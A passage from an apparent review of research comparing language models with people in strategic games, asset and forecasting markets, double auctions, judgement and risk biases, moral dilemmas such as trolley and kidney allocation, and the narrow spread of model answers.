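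A player's request shows how many steps of reasoning they used only if they chose it by undercutting the other player. Requests of 19 or 20 would then imply fewer steps than people use, but some models seem to have chosen them in other ways. In the explanations that Gao and colleagues collected, Claude 3 Opus justified high requests as fairer to the other player, and both Claude models sometimes misread the rule and assumed that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more. GPT-4 attributed its choice of 19 to a dislike of losses, but that does not explain its choices, because it made the same ones in a version where every request from 11 to 19 cost the player the same amount. These look like failures to understand or engage with the game, so calling them "level 1" overstates the reasoning involved.

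Asking for 19 is the best reply to an opponent who asks for 20, as several of these models often did, so it is not necessarily a mistake. But it is a poor reply to people, who most often ask for 17.

The models could usually recite the instructions of the beauty contest but almost never those of the 11–20 game, so familiarity may explain part of the contrast. All eight models predate reasoning models.

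### Fighting over nine states

*Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) also found that models played at lower levels than people, but with large differences between strong and weak models. The experiment used tournaments of the game Colonel Blotto, presented as an election. Each player divides 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it, and whoever wins more states wins the match.

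The simplest plan, which the researchers call level 0, is to spread the trips evenly, about 11 to each state. An opponent can beat it by giving up one state and sending that state's trips to the others. This is level 1, and at each higher level the player gives up one more state. A level 4 player concentrates on five states, the smallest majority. In the tournament with 207 strategies from people and 207 from 26 models, 48% of the human strategies were at level 4 and 7% were at level 0. Of the model strategies, 19% were at level 4 and 27% were at level 0.

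People took all ten top places, but the models ranged from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A win was worth one point and a tie half a point, and each strategy played 413 matches. People averaged about 238 points and models about 175, as calculated from the models' published scores. The best models scored above the human average, with Gemini 2.5 Pro averaging 294, Grok 4 averaging 291 and GPT-5 averaging 277.

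### Asset markets and the price that theory predicts

The same question about other people's expectations arises in markets. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each period with equal probability, so 0.7 on average. Cash earns 5% interest, so 14 units of cash also earn 0.7 per period. The experimenter buys back every share for 14 at the end. The share is therefore worth 14 throughout, and economists call this its fundamental value.

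A trader might still pay 20 if she expects to sell at 25 before the end. When enough traders think this way, their buying pushes the price up, which seems to confirm their expectations. This is a bubble, and it bursts when traders stop expecting the price to rise. People regularly create bubbles in such experiments, even when they have enough information to calculate the value.

Henning and colleagues ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six models from 2023 and 2024. Each model market contained 20 copies of one model. The average human price typically differed from the fundamental value by about 21 units, compared with 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o. These differences are calculated here as the square roots of the published mean squared errors.

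The other models were less accurate but still much closer to 14 than people were. GPT-3.5 was about 5 units away and xAI's Grok-2 about 4. Their prices were somewhat correlated with the average human price (0.49 and 0.56), so they resembled people more in the shape of the price curve than in its height. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering, which neither theory nor human behaviour predicts.

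These results suggested that AI traders would make markets calmer. Later work tested a wider range of models in a market where expectations affect prices more directly, and the results were more complicated.

### How forecasts create the price they predict

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, recreated a 2008 experiment by Cars Hommes and colleagues in which participants forecast prices instead of trading. Six players each predict the next period's price, and the current price is

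price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 5% the interest rate. The fundamental value is 3/0.05, or 60. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60. But if everyone predicts 100, the price is 98.1, so the shared mistake looks almost correct. Players earn up to 1,300 points per period for accuracy, and this error would cost each of them only about 96.

Following the trend can make the price rise faster and faster. Suppose the last two prices were 70 and 80. The players don't yet know the current price, so they have to forecast two periods past the last known one, and extending the trend gives 100. That forecast makes the current price 98.1, instead of the 90 that the trend implied. If the players then extend the new trend, the next price is about 131. The rise has to end when forecasts reach their limit of 1,000, because the price can then be no higher than 955.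 Once prices stop rising, following the trend drives them down.

The participants do not know the formula, but they know the average dividend and the interest rate, so they could calculate the fundamental value of 60. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues tested 15 models, with six copies of one model in each market and 50 periods per run. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table shows the human markets and some of the models.

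| Players | Runs with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods to reach the peak | Periods for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People* | 5 of 6 | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 617% | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 6 | 26% | – | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 of 6 | 1% | – | – |
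| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 | 0% | – | – |

Five of the 15 models produced bubbles. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven also avoided bubbles but did not forecast as theory predicts, since at least 79% of the individual players in their markets made systematically biased forecasts. Qwen3-14B behaved most like people overall, but its bubbles grew faster and deflated more slowly than theirs.

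Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues suggest that bubbles form only with models of middling ability, which can extrapolate a trend but do not settle on the fundamental value. As evidence, they report that Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when they switched off its reasoning. Reasoning therefore made this model more human-like and took it further from the fundamental value. In the beauty contest, by contrast, larger models had played closer to the theoretical solution.

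Even a bubble can be consistent with economic theory. If all players expect the gap between the price and 60 to grow by 5% per period, the formula makes it grow at that rate. Only one in six of o3's bubbles grew provably faster than this, compared with all of o3-mini's.

### When the other traders follow trends

A model that prices correctly when trading with copies of itself may behave differently when trading with other models. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues put six different models into one market. When trading only with their own copies, two of them had produced bubbles, two had kept the price near 60 and two had done neither. About half of the 50 mixed runs ended in a bubble, although the bubble-forming models were in the minority.

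They also placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Switching made sense because a forecast earns nothing if it misses the price by more than 7. If five players forecast 500 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 409 and the sixth player earns nothing. The best forecast depends on what the others do, just as 0 is a losing guess in a beauty contest against ordinary people.

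Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen players in its market. GPT-5 mini earned 320, compared with 406 for the Qwen players in its market. Gemini's written justifications included predictions of the other players' forecasts, while GPT-5 mini moved more gradually from the fundamental value to the trend. Bubbles formed and burst slightly faster with Gemini in the market than with six Qwen players, and more slowly with GPT-5 mini. Gemini profited from anticipating others better, but this did not make the market more stable.

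### A price that nobody can calculate

People come close to the theoretical outcome in the double auction, but current models do not. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Eleven buyers each have a maximum price, and eleven sellers each have a minimum. Both sets of limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At $2.00, six buyers are willing to buy and six sellers are willing to sell, so theory predicts six trades at that price. No trader can work this out, because each knows only her own limit. Buyers and sellers post offers, and a trade happens when someone accepts the best offer on the other side.

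Smith's traders still approached the equilibrium price of $2.00, with the typical distance of trades from it falling from 11.8% to 3.5% over five rounds. The table compares the final rounds, with model figures averaged over ten runs. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders realised. The comparison gives no efficiency figure for people.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Typical distance from $2.00 | Efficiency |
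|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People* | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The smallest model did best, and only its markets clearly improved over the rounds. The larger GPT-5.4 usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed before trading. Each round allowed at most 300 turns, and closing a $1.00 gap in one-cent steps takes 100, so many profitable trades never happened. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might have allowed more trades, but a market that takes longer to reach the right price also wastes more before it gets there.

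Holding out for another cent is risky when the round may end first, though it can look like hard bargaining. A buyer with a limit of $3.00 who could buy at $2.20 risks losing 80 cents of profit by trying to save one more cent.

### Is human play the theoretical solution plus something extra?

Teo has proposed a general explanation for the differences in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*. It treats each human decision as the sum of two parts:

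human choice = classical solution + δ,

model choice = classical solution.

The classical solution is what standard theory prescribes, usually the game-theoretic prediction. The extra term δ represents people's predictable departures from that solution, which occur because they cannot do the full calculation and use shortcuts instead. Teo argues that models have no such term in well-known games because the solutions appear in their training text, so a model can retrieve the answer without calculating it. Under the hypothesis, models may still make errors of their own in unfamiliar games.

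One way to test this is to divide a model's distance from the classical solution by people's distance from it. The hypothesis predicts a ratio of 0. A ratio of 1 means the model is as far from the solution as people are, and a higher ratio means it is further away. The table gives this ratio for results from this section and the two before it.

| Experiment and measure of distance | Model | People | Model's distance | Ratio |
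|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading market: distance from 14 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Beauty contest, two thirds: average guess | Llama 4 Maverick | 36.7 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Beauty contest, two thirds: average guess | GPT-4o mini | 36.7 | 22.2 | 0.6 |
| Forecasting market: overpricing | Gemini 3 Flash | 240% | 0% | 0 |
| Forecasting market: overpricing | o3-mini | 240% | 617% | 2.6 |
| Single prisoner's dilemma: cooperation | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 65% | 1.8 |
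| Dictator game: share given | GPT-4o | 28% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Double auction, last round: distance from $2.00 | GPT-5.4 mini | 3.5% | 11.7% | 3.3 |

In the beauty contest, capable models guess lower than people, and so closer to the game-theoretic solution of 0, but most still guess well above it. GPT-4o mini's ratio of 0.6 places it between people and the solution, whereas a model that had retrieved the solution would guess 0.

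The dictator game is a more serious problem for the idea that models learned game-theoretic solutions from their training text. It is one of the best-known games in economics, so its solution of giving nothing must be common in that text, yet most models give more than people do. GPT-3.5 also cooperates more than people do in the prisoner's dilemma, where the standard solution is to defect.

Limited computation is also a poor explanation of why people give in the dictator game. A dictator who wants as much money as possible can see without calculating that she should keep it all.

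Teo allows the classical solution to differ from the game-theoretic prediction. Calling an even split the classical solution of the dictator game could therefore make the hypothesis fit, but it would conflict with Teo's own example of the ultimatum game, which puts concern for fairness into δ, the part that models are supposed to lack.

A narrower version of the claim would apply only to competitive games, where fairness matters less. Affonso found that models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation, which supports a distinction of this kind. The forecasting market is a clear counterexample, because o3-mini overpriced the asset more than twice as much as people did, even though the solution only requires dividing 3 by 0.05 and the method is in any finance textbook. The double auction is not a clear counterexample, because the price depends on other people's private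 limits, so traders cannot retrieve it.

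## Do AI models show the same biases in judgement and moral choice?

Large models from 2023 and 2024 shared many human biases when they chose between gambles or payments, but far fewer when they judged how likely something was. Newer reasoning models mostly choose the option that pays more on average, but people often do not. In moral dilemmas, some models favour inaction more strongly than people do, while others are more willing than people to sacrifice one person to save several. The wording of the questions explains part of this disagreement.

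### What people want and what they think is likely

Preferences are what a person wants, including how much they mind risk, loss and delay, while beliefs are what they think is true or likely. Someone deciding whether to insure a bicycle needs a belief about the chance of theft and a preference about how much to pay to avoid the risk. Two people who agree on the chance can reasonably decide differently, but if they disagree about the chance for the same bicycle, at least one of them is wrong.

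One of Tversky and Kahneman's belief questions describes two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asks which has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The correct answer is the small hospital, because small samples vary more. The probability of such a day is about 15% there and 7% at the large hospital. The most common answer is that the two have about the same number.

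Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 pair of gambles, which Bini and colleagues also used, tests preferences. One question gives the player $1,000 and offers a sure gain of $500 or an even chance of gaining $1,000. The other gives her $2,000 and offers a sure loss of $500 or an even chance of losing $1,000. In both, she ends up with $1,500 if she takes the sure option, and with $1,000 or $2,000 if she gambles. Suppose she values a total sum at its square root, so extra money matters less the more she has. The sure option is then worth √1,500 = 38.7 to her and the gamble (√1,000 + √2,000)/2 = 38.2, so she takes the sure option both times.

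Most people take the sure gain but gamble on the loss. Kahneman and Tversky explained this by proposing that people value changes in wealth rather than total wealth, and that each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. If the value of a gain is its square root, a sure $500 is worth 22.4 and a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth 15.8, which is half of √1,000. For losses these values are negative, so the gamble, at −15.8, is less painful than the sure loss, at −22.4.

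### Sixteen classic questions

Bini and colleagues used this pair and fifteen other published questions. In total, six questions were about preferences and ten about beliefs. They tested twelve models, taking a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta). They ran every question 100 times at temperature 0.5, and put linked questions into one prompt so that the model answered both in the same run.

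The table shows the most common type of answer from the four large models. Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain, and narrow framing means judging a choice in isolation. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Hyperbolic discounting is greater impatience about a delay that starts now than about an equal delay that starts later.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
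|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gain, but gamble on the loss | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Rational, 100% |
| Loss aversion | Rational, 100% | Human-like, 66% | Human-like, 88% | Rational, 100% |
| Weighting of small probabilities | Rational, 92% | Other, 100% | Other, 100% | Other, 72% |
| Narrow framing | Human-like, 81% | Other, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% |
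| Ambiguity aversion | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Rational, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 100% | Human-like, 93% |
| *Belief questions with mostly rational answers* | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Compared with the older models, the newer large ones were 23 percentage points less likely to answer preference questions rationally and 27 points more likely to answer them as most people do. On belief questions, however, they were 41 points more likely to be rational. Compared with smaller models of the same generation, large models gave rational answers less often on preference questions, by 33 points, and more often on belief questions, by 24 points. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes the models' preferences more like people's, while more data and computing power improve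 their beliefs.

With a hundred runs, the study measures precisely how one model answers one question, but its claim about preferences rests on only six questions. GPT-4 answered three of them rationally and three the way people do. None of the four large models gave the human answer on small probabilities. People prefer a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, but would rather lose a sure $5 than face a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000. The comparison by size is also rough, because many of the sizes are unofficial estimates and the study treats GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4 without giving a size for GPT-4o.

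Two longer tasks gave similar results. In the first, models saw a chart of 40 past values and forecast the next ones. The values drifted back towards their average at a fixed rate. For example, if 20% of any deviation carries over to the next period and the latest value is 50 above average, the best forecast is 10 above average. People expect deviations to last longer than they do, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The larger GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to correct when forecasting one period ahead, but made the same error as people when forecasting five periods ahead.

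The second task, on preferences, asked models how much of 1,000 units they would invest in a stock after seeing a chart of its price. Visually striking price movements, which influence human investors, generally influenced the larger models' choices more than the smaller models'. Telling a model to think of itself as a rational investor had little effect on its answers to the sixteen questions, raising the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points for preferences and 3.3 for beliefs.

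An older result fits the finding that earlier models had less human-like preferences. According to Bini and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo made more economically rational choices than people in several kinds of decision, and that its choices varied less. Rational here means consistent with some stable set of preferences, whatever they are. For example, a shopper is inconsistent if she buys basket A for $10 when basket B costs $8, and later buys B for $13 when A costs $8. Her first choice suggests she prefers A, and her second suggests she prefers B. A model can pass a test of consistency without having human or sensible preferences, since a shopper who always spent all her money on salt would also pass.

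### How loss-averse are people?

A model's refusal of a gamble is human-like only if people would refuse it too, but researchers disagree about how strong people's loss aversion is. The usual measure, λ, is how heavily someone weighs a loss relative to an equal gain. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) estimates λ from coin tosses that either win $6 or lose an amount that may be smaller or larger. Someone who accepts a possible loss of $4 but refuses one of $5 has a λ between 6/5 and 6/4, so the paper records the midpoint, 1.35.

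Three meta-analyses give very different averages for λ, the weight people give a loss relative to an equal gain. One reports 1.96, another reports 1.31, and a reanalysis of the first study's data gives 1.07 for gambles with gains and losses of equal size. If a coin toss wins $6 or loses $5, the typical person would be expected to accept it at a λ of 1.07, because the loss weighs 5.35, but refuse it at 1.31, because the loss weighs 6.55. Whether a model that accepts is less loss-averse than people therefore depends on which meta-analysis is used as the benchmark.

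The same study found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B readily copy what they read about people. When Yechiam and Tarabeih gave them a scientific report on loss aversion, the strength of the bias in the report predicted its strength in the models' own choices, even though the report called it a bias. In another experiment, the models read that people prefer 12 "Tenits" to 11 "Tanas", two invented currencies of equal value. Anyone would prefer the larger sum, so the preference is no reason to favour either currency, but the models still favoured Tenits. When a model gives a human-like answer to a famous question, it may likewise be repeating what it has read about people's choices.

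### Risky choices by newer models

The models in Bini and colleagues' study are now two or more generations old. The closest test of newer models is *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. Ge and colleagues wrote three new pairs of gambles that resemble classic ones, rather than repeating the sixteen questions. They varied the order of the options, whether the gambles involved gains or losses, and whether they asked for an explanation.

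The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical player who always picks the option with the highest average payoff. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues picked gambles in which people tend not to maximise the average payoff. No leading model's choices closely matched people's. Haiku's were the closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with human choices.

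The trend towards human-like preferences therefore did not continue in these reasoning models, at least for choices between gambles. But the two studies define rationality differently. In the 1979 pair, Bini and colleagues count a model as rational if it takes the safe option for both gains and losses. Ge and colleagues judge choices by their average payoff, so a cautious model scores lower whenever the gamble pays more on average. In their study, players also score higher for consistency between gains and losses if they reverse their choice when every gain becomes a loss, as a payoff maximiser would. People who take sure gains but gamble on losses also reverse their choice, which may explain the surprising result that people seemed less sensitive to framing than GPT-4.1 and the other non-reasoning models.

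The way choices were presented also affected how closely the models resembled people. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past outcomes, the leading models' choices moved closer to human ones, and the non-reasoning models' choices moved the most. People's choices instead moved closer to those of the payoff maximiser.

A framing effect can also exist without changing a model's choices. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a classic framing problem. Jev chose the certain option in all 500 runs that described the outcomes as gains and in 485 of the 500 that described them as losses, so it showed little of the human tendency to gamble when outcomes are described as losses. In an edited version, Jev chose the certain option every time, but describing the outcomes as losses lowered the probability it assigned to the risky option by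 an average of 10.7 percentage points, the opposite of the human effect.

There is less evidence on how models treat delayed rewards. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, reports that models discount future rewards more heavily than people do, though their choices between gambles are more consistent. Steep discounting is not necessarily hyperbolic discounting, which makes choices inconsistent over time. Someone who always demands 20% extra for each week of waiting is very impatient but consistent.

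*The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on a wider set of biases and found that they gave answers in line with a human bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. Larger models showed less bias, as they did on Bini and colleagues' belief questions.

### Using base rates, and judging people who use them

A belief can be statistically sound and still offend. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, repeated experiments in which people had first reasoned about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, learned that one of the two had performed surgery, and estimated again. Bayes' rule gives the correct revision:

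new odds = old odds × (share of doctors who operate / share of nurses who operate).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that the man is the doctor, and that 40% of doctors and 2% of nurses perform surgery. If the man operated, the odds that he is the doctor rise from 2.3 to 1 to 47 to 1, or a 98% chance. If the woman operated, the chance that she is the doctor is 90%. The gap comes entirely from the different starting estimates, or base rates, of 70% for the man and 30% for the woman.

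GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as people, and both were near the correct answer. But in at least 99% of runs they estimated the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. Bayes' rule then gives 100% whether the man or the woman operated, so the base rate doesn't affect the answer and the task is a weak test of whether a model uses it. The order of the questions also mattered. Claude answered 100% in all 210 runs where it estimated the shares first, but its median answer was 95% when it estimated them last.

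In a separate task, the models judged a person who had reasoned from base rates in the same way. People tend to rate such a person as unintelligent and immoral, and often call the reasoning sexist, even though they reason that way themselves. The models did this even more than people do.

Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy. The moral part of that criticism is debatable, since someone can accept a statistic and still think it unfair to apply it to an individual. Rating a person as less competent for a correct calculation is harder to defend. It also means that a model that answers belief questions well may still mark other people's good answers unfairly, which matters if it grades essays or screens job applicants.

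### Doing nothing and answering "no"

For *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 realistic dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to 285 people from a representative US sample. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did in nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought. In the other thirteen, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing, the models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing, even when acting might have helped more people.

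The models were also more likely to answer "no", regardless of which action "no" stood for. In an example from 404 Media, your roommate has a serious problem while you are in a meeting. One version asks whether you leave to help, and the other asks whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. The models tended to answer "no" to both, which is a contradiction.

Asking both versions makes it possible to separate the two tendencies. Let *a* be the share of answers that would favour helping if wording had no effect, and *b* the share that the word "no" attracts away from "yes" in each version. Then

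share of "yes" to leaving = *a* − *b*,

share of "yes" to staying = (1 − *a*) − *b*.

If a model answers "yes" to leaving 30% of the time and "yes" to staying 50% of the time, the total is 80%. The 20-point shortfall from 100% is twice *b*, so *b* is 10 points and *a* is 40%. A researcher who asked only about leaving would report that the model helps 30% of the time, and one who asked only about staying would report 50%. If the model always answers "no" to both questions, researchers can't tell from its answers whether it favours helping.

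Cheung, Maier and Lieder ran a second study with 474 new participants and logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The models still favoured both inaction and "no", so their preference for inaction is not just a side effect of favouring "no". The result was the same for everyday dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?". People also favoured inaction in some dilemmas, but less strongly, and they did not systematically favour "no".

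The lean towards "no" also appears outside moral questions. People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for this tendency and found the opposite. In English, replacing neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* compared two-way choices with continuous scales and also reports a consistent negative bias when models judged value statements and rated the sentiment of texts.

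Labels other than "yes" and "no" also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models cannot stand. This strong conclusion applies best to studies that used a single format, and Cheung, Maier and Lieder varied theirs.

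### One life against five

A preference for inaction is hard to reconcile with studies of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. A utilitarian would divert it because fewer people would die, while a deontologist holds that some acts are wrong even when they save more lives.

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave this and similar dilemmas to OpenAI models and found that their decisions differed markedly from people's. The abstract of the version published in 2026, as quoted in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), describes GPT-4 as "outright utilitarian". GPT-4 largely ignored instructions to decide on deontological grounds, whereas o3-mini followed them faithfully. GPT-3.5 often refused to decide. Among models from other developers, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo had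 a strong utilitarian bias, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people.

GPT-4 thus appears willing to act for the greater good in these dilemmas, while the related GPT-4 Turbo was among the models that favoured inaction in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's dilemmas. A bias towards answering "no" could contribute to this difference, because it would make the same model look more utilitarian when choosing between two labelled outcomes than when answering "Do you divert the trolley?". But it can't fully explain the difference, since the preference for inaction persisted when the questions were reworded. The dilemmas also differ in content, as the trolley problem is a textbook case with a numerical trade-off, while assisted suicide and whistleblowing have less certain consequences. Running both sets of dilemmas on the same model, with both versions of each question, would show how much of the difference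 comes from the dilemmas' content.

Other studies also find that content matters. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas in exactly the words that people had seen, and reported that the models' choices depended on context rather than following a general utilitarian bias. When a model declined to choose, the researchers pressed it to pick an option. A study that left out refusals instead could get different percentages from the same model. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details to dilemmas, such as the consequences of an act or the relationship between the people involved. Nearly all of their 22 models shifted towards breaking a moral rule.

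Models agree with people more when the choice is easy. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* asked 52 models whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Proprietary models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters made choices fairly close to people's, for example in putting humans before animals and saving more lives. Updating a model did not necessarily bring its choices closer to people's.

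### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a study led from Penn State University, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Format is less of a problem here because the main task has no "yes" or "no" answer. They used scenarios from earlier studies of people and tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

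When the patients differed in only one way, the models usually agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Models and people disagreed about children and other dependents. People favoured the patient with more, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer.

Models and people differed more when they had to weigh one advantage against another. In one experiment, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient, who were aged 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but many models did the reverse. DeepSeek's two models always chose the younger patient, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker, regardless of the patients' other attributes.

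A points system shows how weighing several factors differs from looking only at age. A patient might get 3 points for being young, 2 for drinking rarely and 2 for being healthy. A young, healthy heavy drinker then beats an old, healthy light drinker by 5 points to 4, because age counts for more than drinking. But the same old patient beats a young heavy drinker with cancer by 4 points to 3. Some people made choices of this kind, which a rule that looks only at age can't produce. When patients differ in only one respect, both rules give the same answer, so those comparisons can't distinguish them.

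When one patient was better in every respect, over 90% of people usually agreed, and the models matched them closely. In cases chosen because they divide people, most models often favoured a different patient from the human majority. The models gave more weight to expected years of life gained and to hours worked after the transplant, while people gave more to time on the waiting list and to obesity. Fetzer (2026) notes in *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State report on the study, that the participants had no specified medical training. Their majority choices are therefore a benchmark for lay opinion rather than medical practice.

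Dickerson and colleagues also repeated the first experiment with a third option, flipping a coin. People used it across most of the scenarios, but the models almost never did. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so far less than people. Changing the third option to "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" affected some models, but they still rarely chose it. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer's report that people may flip the coin because they do not want to be responsible for the choice. If so, a model that always picks a patient is not necessarily more certain than people about who deserves the kidney.

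## Why do AI answers vary less than people's, and does this exaggerate effects?

In the harder kidney cases, people disagreed about who should get the transplant, while some models chose the same kind of patient every time. People's answers vary because they differ in what they value, what they know and how attentive they are, whereas repeated runs all come from one model. This lack of variation exaggerates experimental effects whenever researchers measure them in standard deviations. Models also overestimate effects measured in raw points, which the lack of variation only partly explains.

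### A thousand runs with one answer

The first clear examples came from OpenAI models of 2022 and 2023. Aher and colleagues simulated a wisdom-of-crowds experiment, in which the average of many rough guesses can be close to the truth because high and low guesses cancel out. Most of the simulated participants gave the exact melting temperature of aluminium, so there was little error to cancel. Aher and colleagues called this a "hyper-accuracy distortion". In their other three experiments, larger models simulated people more faithfully than smaller ones, but here they did no better and possibly worse. Earlier GPT models did not seem to have the distortion, so the researchers suspected that it came from the extra training that makes assistants more truthful.

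The same problem appeared when Aher and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a story about Alice, a five-year-old who wonders how long a trip to the moon would take. Alice uses her fingers and toes to calculate, correctly, that travelling 238,900 miles at 60 miles per hour would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, found equally uniform answers to questions of taste and opinion, which, unlike the question about aluminium, have no correct answer. They gave text-davinci-003 fourteen studies from Many Labs 2, a project that had repeated classic psychology experiments with thousands of new participants, and ran each study about 1,000 times at temperature 1. In six of the fourteen, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a question the analysis depended on, so the planned comparison was impossible.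 Park and colleagues named this the "correct answer" effect, because the answers were about as uniform as people's answers to 2 + 2.

The table compares some of these answers with those of the Many Labs 2 participants.

| Question | People | Model | Model, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own political views | 38% liberal, 39% moderate, 23% conservative | Over 99% conservative | Over 99% liberal |
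| A film star's kiss or $50 | 51% kiss | 100% kiss | 100% kiss |
| A 1% chance of the kiss or of the $50 | 47% kiss | 100% kiss | 54% kiss |
| Pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five people | 17% permissible | 0% permissible | Under 1% permissible |

Uniform answers can depend on the order of the options, so they are not a sign of firm opinions. When Park and colleagues reversed the options, three of the nine uniform answers changed. On politics, nearly every run picked whichever option came last. In another study, 99% of runs gave a company chairman "a lot of praise" for a helpful side effect, but 96% gave "no praise" when the order was reversed.

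The other six were more stable, and varying the personas did not necessarily make the answers vary. Park and colleagues repeated the trolley question with personas that randomly combined age, race, religion and other traits, such as a Black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. In all 982 runs, the answer was still that pushing the man is impermissible.

### The spread of answers in 2026

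Recent models are far more capable, but most still give too narrow a range of answers. In November 2026, Saxena and colleagues compared eight language models with ten decision models, a newer type of AI that gives a probability for each option in a fixed set instead of writing an answer. Jev, which showed the reversed framing effect in the previous section, is a decision model. The results below are for the four that score highest on general tests of decision-making.

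The first comparison used a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which asks American households what they would do with 10% more or 10% less income. Each question has seven possible answers, such as saving all the extra money or spending some and saving some. The researchers built 1,000 personas from real respondents' age, sex, race, state, education, marital status, employment and income, and each model answered once for every persona.

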